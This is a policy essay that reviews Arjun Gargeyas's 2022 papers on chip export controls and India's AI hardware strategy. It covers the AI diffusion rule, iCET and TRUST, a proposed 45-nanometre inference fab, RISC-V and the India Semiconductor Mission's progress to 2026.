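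American sales of chipmaking machines to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, although these figures exclude sales through third countries. Gargeyas was right that controls would not stop China's chip industry, but the October 2022 rules seem to have slowed its most advanced part considerably more than he expected.

Nobody has tested a complete ban, because the US government kept changing what it let Nvidia sell to China. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. BIS restricted the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. BIS restricted the H20 in 2025 but licensed it within months in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

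Gargeyas had expected export controls to work far better against Russia than against China. In *The Semiconductor Question in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), Gargeyas, Pareek and Kotasthane predicted "chip import starvation" for Russia. The difference is reasonable because Russia's most advanced fab had only recently reached 65 nanometres and the country bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips. It could not fall back on its own industry, and suppliers had little to lose by cutting it off.

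The prediction was still too strong. Western chips continued to reach Russia, largely through distributors in China, according to *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*. The March 2022 paper correctly predicted that Russia would turn to China, but it also predicted that the threat of American sanctions would make Chinese firms cautious and that leading-edge chips would stay out of reach. Chips also reached Russia through India. A Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold Russian buyers more than 1,000 servers with H100 chips in 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*.

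### The case for siding with the United States

Gargeyas and colleagues argue in the AI hardware paper that India must side with Washington to develop an AI hardware industry, and they give American restrictions on selling AI chips to Chinese buyers as the reason. These restrictions predate the October rules. They hoped above all that India would gain access to research on training hardware, which they did not expect it to build soon.

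Three months later, Gargeyas warned in his December brief that unilateral American controls "can hamper the chances of other countries" to get critical materials and equipment. The AI hardware paper similarly lists American ownership of EDA software among the threats to Indian firms, although it also recommends the United States as a partner.

Both positions can be true, because if India cannot replace American technology, it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the supplier. In November 2023, the Carnegie Endowment clarified this dependence by comparing export controls with tariffs. American tariffs on Chinese goods gave third countries a cost advantage, but export controls threaten access to technologies that usually have no substitute, even for a buyer with plenty of capital.

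Gargeyas does not mention that full alignment with the United States would require India to give up some of the independence in foreign policy that its governments have guarded for decades. The countries exempt from the Russia rules had announced similar restrictions themselves. India has not joined those sanctions and has bought a great deal of Russian oil and weaponry. The March 2022 paper noted that India manufactured chips for GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, and that the controls might hurt this trade.

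Buying both American and Chinese chips is also difficult. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls, because it believed Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls. An Indian company that bought Ascend chips as a backup could therefore lose its access to Nvidia's.

That same month, Washington told suppliers of chip-design (EDA) software that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. China regained access to the software because it controlled the supply of magnets that American manufacturers needed. India has no comparable leverage in the chip supply chain, which makes a dispute with Washington more dangerous for India than for China.

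### iCET and the hope of bypassing controls

India and the United States cooperated mainly through the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). The two governments announced it in May 2022, as the Observer Research Foundation's *India-US relationship in a new tech order* recounts, and held the inaugural meeting in January 2023. Gargeyas's September and December 2022 papers do not mention it, but he wrote about it separately.

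His first comment, an opinion piece in The Quint titled *For India-US Partnership on New Tech, China Is One of Many Challenges*, was lukewarm. He called iCET "just an extension" of existing cooperation and did not mention export controls. He wanted the initiative to focus on researcher exchanges, academic fellowships and funding for projects with practical results.

He was much more hopeful after the inaugural meeting. In South Asian Voices' *How the US-India iCET Can Drive New Age Technology Diplomacy*, he acknowledged that the two countries had never trusted each other enough to share critical information, especially on defence, but he thought the partnership would help India get easy access to digital infrastructure and "bypass the export control restrictions". He does not explain how, though the most likely basis is an American promise at the meeting to work with Congress to lower barriers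 to exporting high-performance computing technology to India.

This claim is stronger than anything in the 2022 papers. It partly answers Gargeyas's own warning that export controls would hamper other countries, since it suggests India could negotiate its way around them. Doing so required more than goodwill between security advisers. By October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment was reporting talk of "iCET fatigue" and pointed questions from congressional staff about what more India could do. One concrete chip project had emerged the month before, a planned fab in India for military and other security uses, with the US Space Force as a partner.

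### The AI diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have controlled sales of advanced AI chips worldwide. Its main purpose was to stop China from getting computing power through third countries. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
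| II | Most other countries | Licences, with limits on total computing power |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

India was in Tier II, while Japan, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea were in Tier I. This made India the only member of the Quad without free access. Despite two years of iCET, India did not get the exemption that Gargeyas had expected.

The limits would have given a Tier II country a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the quota, so the limits would have had little effect on India's universities and start-ups. Approved data centres could buy more, but a company planning one of the largest AI data centres, which can hold more than 100,000 chips, would have needed special approval.

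The limits never took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. India returned to the earlier system, under which BIS requires licences to send AI chips to specified countries, or to companies anywhere with Chinese headquarters or parents. India is not one of those countries, so an Indian-owned data centre could generally import Nvidia's best chips without a licence. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted reports that the White House intended to replace the rescinded rule, so India could not count on keeping this access.

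### TRUST and Pax Silica

Trump and Modi renamed the partnership TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology, in February 2025, according to Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group*. They promised a plan for building large AI data centres in India with American technology. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan went further and offered American chips, models and software to countries that joined "America's AI alliance". The offer fits the AI hardware paper's reasoning quite well because it rewards countries for aligning with the United States by giving them access to its technology, though it is also a sales drive for American companies.

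Six months after launching TRUST, the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of that as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. Chips were exempt, but the episode showed that a technology partnership gives India little protection when the two governments disagree about something else.

Relations improved in February 2026, when the US and India agreed on a framework for a trade deal and promised to increase trade in technology, including GPUs. That month India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, which Washington had launched without India in December 2025. Members sign a declaration of shared aims, which lets India take part in the discussions but gives it no legal right to American chips.

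## What India should build: older-generation fabs, inference chips and open designs

India cannot count on American AI chips, so it matters which chips it could make itself. In September 2022, Gargeyas and colleagues examined this question using a SWOT analysis, which lists a plan's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. They concluded that India should build an older-generation fab for inference chips and rely on partners for research on training hardware.

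### Three reasons for an AI hardware policy

The authors first argue that buyers are moving from general-purpose chips to application-specific ones. They cite a market-research forecast that sales of application-specific chips, including AI chips, would rise from $7.6 billion in 2020 to $57.8 billion by 2026. Second, they say inference chips cost less to design and make than training chips, and would give India a better return on its investment than display fabs. Third, they argue that Arm's processor designs handle heavy AI workloads poorly, which creates an opening for RISC-V.

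They also use a 2018 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI chips would bring in about $67 billion by 2025, almost 20% of all chip sales. The forecast was far too low. Nvidia alone sold about that much in AI processors and the systems built around them in the six months to July 2025.

The error supports the authors' general point that AI hardware deserved its own policy. It supports their specific plan much less, because most of the unexpected money went to leading-edge chips for data centres, which a trailing-edge fab cannot make.

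### Strengths and weaknesses

The paper lists India's design workforce, the 2021 subsidies and a few young chip companies, such as Alpha ICs and QpiAI, among the country's strengths. It also cites India's rank of eighth in the world for AI patents between 2002 and 2019, with just over 1,000 patent families.

One of the strengths is doubtful, namely that open-source platforms for parallel computing (splitting a calculation across a chip's many cores) are already available. The article the authors cite for this is about Nvidia's software, and they complain in their own recommendations that a few firms' proprietary code dominates the field.

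The weaknesses are more convincing. Start-ups struggle to afford EDA licences, and without a fab nearby they wait too long to test their chips. Indian universities pay postdoctoral researchers badly, and good labelled data is scarce. Domestic demand is "very limited", so companies would have to export from the start and compete with better American and Chinese products.

The opportunities are mostly public needs that AI might serve. They include translating between Indian languages, monitoring traffic, medical imaging, and detecting crop pests and factory defects. These are reasonable uses, but the authors don't estimate how many chips any of them would need.

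### Regulation and autonomous weapons

Gargeyas and colleagues discuss AI governance almost entirely in terms of its effect on the market. They list regulation as a threat because a law that banned AI from some sectors would reduce demand for the hardware. But they also say that India's lack of a framework for data protection, ethics and standards discourages people from adopting AI hardware. Some rules could increase demand and others reduce it, but Gargeyas and colleagues don't say which.

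The bans they feared have not arrived, and India's approach is closer to the framework they found missing. India passed a data protection law in 2023, and in November 2025 it published AI Governance Guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025) describes the guidelines as aiming to build infrastructure and skills as well as to close regulatory gaps.

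The authors list lethal autonomous weapons, drones and the detection of people crossing the border among the defence uses of AI hardware. They treat these as a market with "guaranteed procurement by the armed forces". They do not discuss human control over autonomous weapons or legal limits on them.

### The fab and the other proposals

The main proposal is a public-private partnership for a fab at 45 nanometres or above, dedicated to AI hardware. The authors argue that an older-generation fab costs less and starts production sooner, and that its nodes are "sufficient for AI hardware production".

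They also want the government to fund open-source projects for designing AI chips. One candidate is ARYABHAT-1, an analog AI chip from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. It is a sensible choice because analog chips suit older fabs. They point to Triton, OpenAI's open programming language for GPUs, as an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA.

Finally, they want to widen two existing subsidies. The Design Linked Incentive would also cover parallel-computing languages, which makes sense because a chip that nobody can program easily will not sell. The scheme for compound semiconductors would pay for research into gallium nitride and silicon carbide for AI. This is less persuasive, because these materials are good at switching high voltages, which can improve a data centre's power supply but does not perform the calculations.

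### Whether older nodes are enough for inference

Good evidence supported the central claim. The authors say Chinese firms made FPGAs for AI at 40 to 55 nanometres, although one of the three they name, Efinix, is Californian. Google's first AI chip, a 28-nanometre design for inference only, ran translation and image models in its data centres from 2015. Mobileye's EyeQ3, the chip behind Tesla's first Autopilot, used a 40-nanometre process.

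Yet the same paper says that firms "will end up using advanced nodes below 28nm" as new training and inference hardware appears, and that this hardware also needs advanced packaging. The authors list India's lack of both as a weakness, then recommend the 45-nanometre fab without returning to the problem. Two of the companies they use as examples have since moved to smaller nodes. Efinix now sells FPGAs at 16 nanometres, and Gowin, one of the Chinese firms, sells them at 22.

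Large language models make the problem much worse. A model of this kind writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. When the chip serves one user, this sets a ceiling on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth (bytes per second) ÷ model size (bytes)

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). A model with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 0.5 GB. The table applies the formula to the H100 and to the processors in two versions of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

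| Chip | Node | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for the 70 GB model | Ceiling for the 0.5 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm family | 3,350 GB/s | 48 tokens/s | 6,700 tokens/s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 28 nm | 12.8 GB/s | 0.18 tokens/s | 26 tokens/s |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | 40 nm | 3.6 GB/s | 0.05 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower because the arithmetic also takes time, and neither Raspberry Pi can fit the larger model in memory. Even with enough memory, the Pi 4 would need more than five seconds per token for that model. The small model's seven tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, so a 40-nanometre chip comes close to being useful for short answers.

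The node is only part of the explanation, because most of the H100's bandwidth comes from the stacked memory inside its package. To match it, India would need advanced packaging as well as a newer fab. The formula also leaves out that a data centre chip can serve many users at once. The chip can read the model's parameters once and calculate a token for each user, so an expensive shared chip can answer more cheaply than many small ones.

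### What an older fab could make

Chips made on older nodes are still good enough to run small models that do one job. Such a chip can listen for a spoken command, notice an unusual vibration in a motor, read a meter or check whether a parking space is free. It can also spot a pest on a leaf, if the farmer can wait a second or two. Prasad and Sahu (2024), in *A Primer on AI Chips*, describe the choice between running AI in cloud data centres, which offer the most processing power, and running it on devices at the edge of the network. Small language models are improving, which should widen the range of jobs that cheap chips can do.

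The self-driving car, the example used to explain inference, doesn't suit the case for older-generation fabs well. Tesla's 2019 driving chip used a 14-nanometre process, and Nvidia's Orin, which is popular with other carmakers, uses an 8-nanometre one.

A fab dedicated to inference chips would also struggle to find enough customers. About 1,300 small chips of 50 square millimetres fit on a 30-centimetre wafer. A fab that processed 50,000 wafers a month, the planned capacity of Tata's fab at Dholera, could make nearly 800 million such chips a year. India buys roughly 150 million smartphones a year, and the authors call domestic demand for AI hardware meagre. A smaller fab would need fewer orders, but each chip would cost more.

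It is also unclear whether the chips would earn much. The authors cite Chinese chips for low-cost televisions to show how cheap inference hardware is. They see this as a reason for India to start with inference chips, but it also means low margins and established Chinese competitors. A general trailing-edge fab that makes some inference chips among many other products is a much safer plan.

### RISC-V and Arm

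Gargeyas and colleagues' technical argument for RISC-V is partly wrong. They say that RISC (reduced instruction set computer) chips have a smaller and simpler set of instructions, which leaves more space for AI functions. But Arm's designs are also RISC, so this doesn't favour RISC-V over Arm. A separate accelerator also usually does the heavy AI work, whichever instruction set the main processor uses.

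Cost and freedom are better reasons to choose RISC-V. It is free to use and reserves part of its instruction set for designers' own additions. A start-up would not need permission to add an instruction for the multiplications that AI models use most. Arm allows custom instructions only on some of its processors. Sunil Shenoy of SiFive, an American company that sells RISC-V designs, based his case to Analytics India Magazine on cost, access and customisation. He has a commercial interest, but these are the real differences.

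The RISC-V instruction set is free, but a company still has to design and test its own processor core or buy one. InCore, an Indian start-up, sells two RISC-V cores. According to Electronics For You, it designed the smaller one to replace Arm's simplest cores in products such as industrial controllers, smart cards and energy meters. A trailing-edge fab could make the chips for these products, so RISC-V and older nodes suit each other well.

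The Indian government launched its Digital India RISC-V programme in April 2022, aiming for commercial chips by December 2023. The programme funds the VEGA processors of C-DAC, a state computing laboratory that told Electronics For You it wanted complete control over the design and source code. Harper, in *India continues to innovate homegrown RISC-V, launches Aries 3.0 board*, describes one of them, the ET1031, as suitable for devices that need at most a very basic display. Shakti, a separate Indian family of RISC-V processors, is the higher-end alternative. In December 2025 C-DAC introduced DHRUV64, which has two cores and runs at 1 gigahertz, enough for industrial equipment but far behind a current phone. Although India has shown that it can design its own processors, there is not yet evidence that many companies want to buy them.

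### Open standards and design tools

In his December brief, Gargeyas extends this argument to the rest of the industry. He wants India to speak for emerging chip powers and work with them to develop open standards, which are technical rules that anyone may use without paying royalties. He says licences make the existing standards hard for start-ups to adopt. He also recognises that an open standard does not guarantee open-source products. For example, anyone can build a private, paid-for design on RISC-V.

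His most useful suggestion is to fund open-source chip-design (EDA) tools, because the US government has shown that it can restrict access to American ones. He cites a partnership between Google and SkyWater, an American chipmaker. SkyWater published the design rules for its 130-nanometre process, which fabs normally keep secret, and Google paid to manufacture open designs. An Indian fab at an older node could also publish its design rules, although he does not propose this. It would probably need public money, because Efabless, the company that organised the production runs for Google, ran out of funding and closed in March 2025.

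India has mostly done the opposite. Bhandari (2025), in *India's Semiconductor Mission*, finds only a limited focus on creating new EDA tools. The government has instead helped 105 companies use advanced design tools, according to The Hitavada's *India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026). This helps start-ups much sooner than an open-source project would, because the commercial tools are better, but it leaves them dependent on the same foreign suppliers.

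### What the India Semiconductor Mission has achieved

By June 2026 the government had approved 12 manufacturing projects, which The Hitavada counts as one silicon fab, two compound-semiconductor fabs and nine packaging plants. *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026) reports that five plants had begun commercial production by 17 September. All five are assembly and testing plants. Micron, Kaynes, CG Semi and Suchi Semicon each run one in Gujarat, and CDIL runs one in Punjab. CG Semi's chips are for cars, scooters and industrial uses, according to Prokerala's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026).

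The only silicon fab, Tata's, is still under construction, so the proposal for an Indian inference-chip fab remains untested. Choosing an older node does not guarantee that a fab gets built. Bhandari recalls that in 2022 the state of Karnataka signed a memorandum for a $3 billion project with a group that included Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli manufacturer. The project would have made analog chips at 65 nanometres, very close to what Gargeyas and Kotasthane had recommended that year, but it never materialised. A larger venture between the Indian group Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn collapsed in 2023.

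The approved projects have investment commitments of more than ₹164,000 crore (about $17 billion), according to Prokerala's *India approves 12 chip projects with investment commitments* (2026), though the full amount may not be spent.

The Design Linked Incentive supports 24 chip-design projects. The Hitavada also reports 23 tape-outs (finished designs sent to a fab), some at advanced nodes. This is progress for companies that had struggled to afford a first chip. But a tape-out may produce only a few samples, so sales would be a much better measure of whether India is gaining chip companies of its own. The government originally wanted at least 20 of the companies it supported to reach annual sales of ₹1,500 crore within five years.

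In July 2026 the government approved a second phase of the programme, worth ₹127,500 crore. Kumar gives this as $13.5 billion, up from about $8 billion, but the earlier budget was worth about $10 billion when the cabinet approved it, and the rupee has fallen since. The budget therefore grew by 68% in rupees but only about 35% in dollars, which matter more for buying imported machines.

The new phase aims for four to five more fabs and opens the Design Linked Incentive to larger companies, with a mechanism for the government to invest alongside others, according to Yadav (2026), in *ISM 2.0 Marks 'Landmark Year' for India's Semiconductor Push*. It also covers equipment, materials, research, training and advanced packaging. Support for advanced packaging addresses one of the main weaknesses identified in the AI hardware paper.

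The list is long for a country that wants to specialise. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, accepts in *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026) that India "cannot do everything at once" and must choose a few priorities. It suggests design, advanced packaging or compound semiconductors. This is close to Gargeyas's view that India should specialise, though the examples don't include inference chips.

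### India's AI computing power

India has expanded its supply of AI chips much faster than its ability to make them. The government's IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion), pays private data-centre companies for access to more than 45,000 GPUs, which it offers to researchers and companies at subsidised rates. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 14 companies had won bids to supply chips from five American businesses, namely Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

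By August 2026 the mission had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 GPUs running nonstop would provide that much in under nine days, so these projects use very little of the supply. The figure apparently excludes the larger blocks for companies that train India's own foundation models. The government promised one such company, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

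Gargeyas and his co-authors listed the shortage of computing power as a weakness in 2022. The mission has done a lot to fix it but has not reduced India's dependence on foreign chips. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) describes India as strong in AI applications and involved in chip design, but dependent on imported computing power. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) wants India to look beyond applications built on other people's infrastructure. A 45-nanometre fab would help with sensors, meters and cameras, but its chips could not replace any of the 45,000 GPUs.
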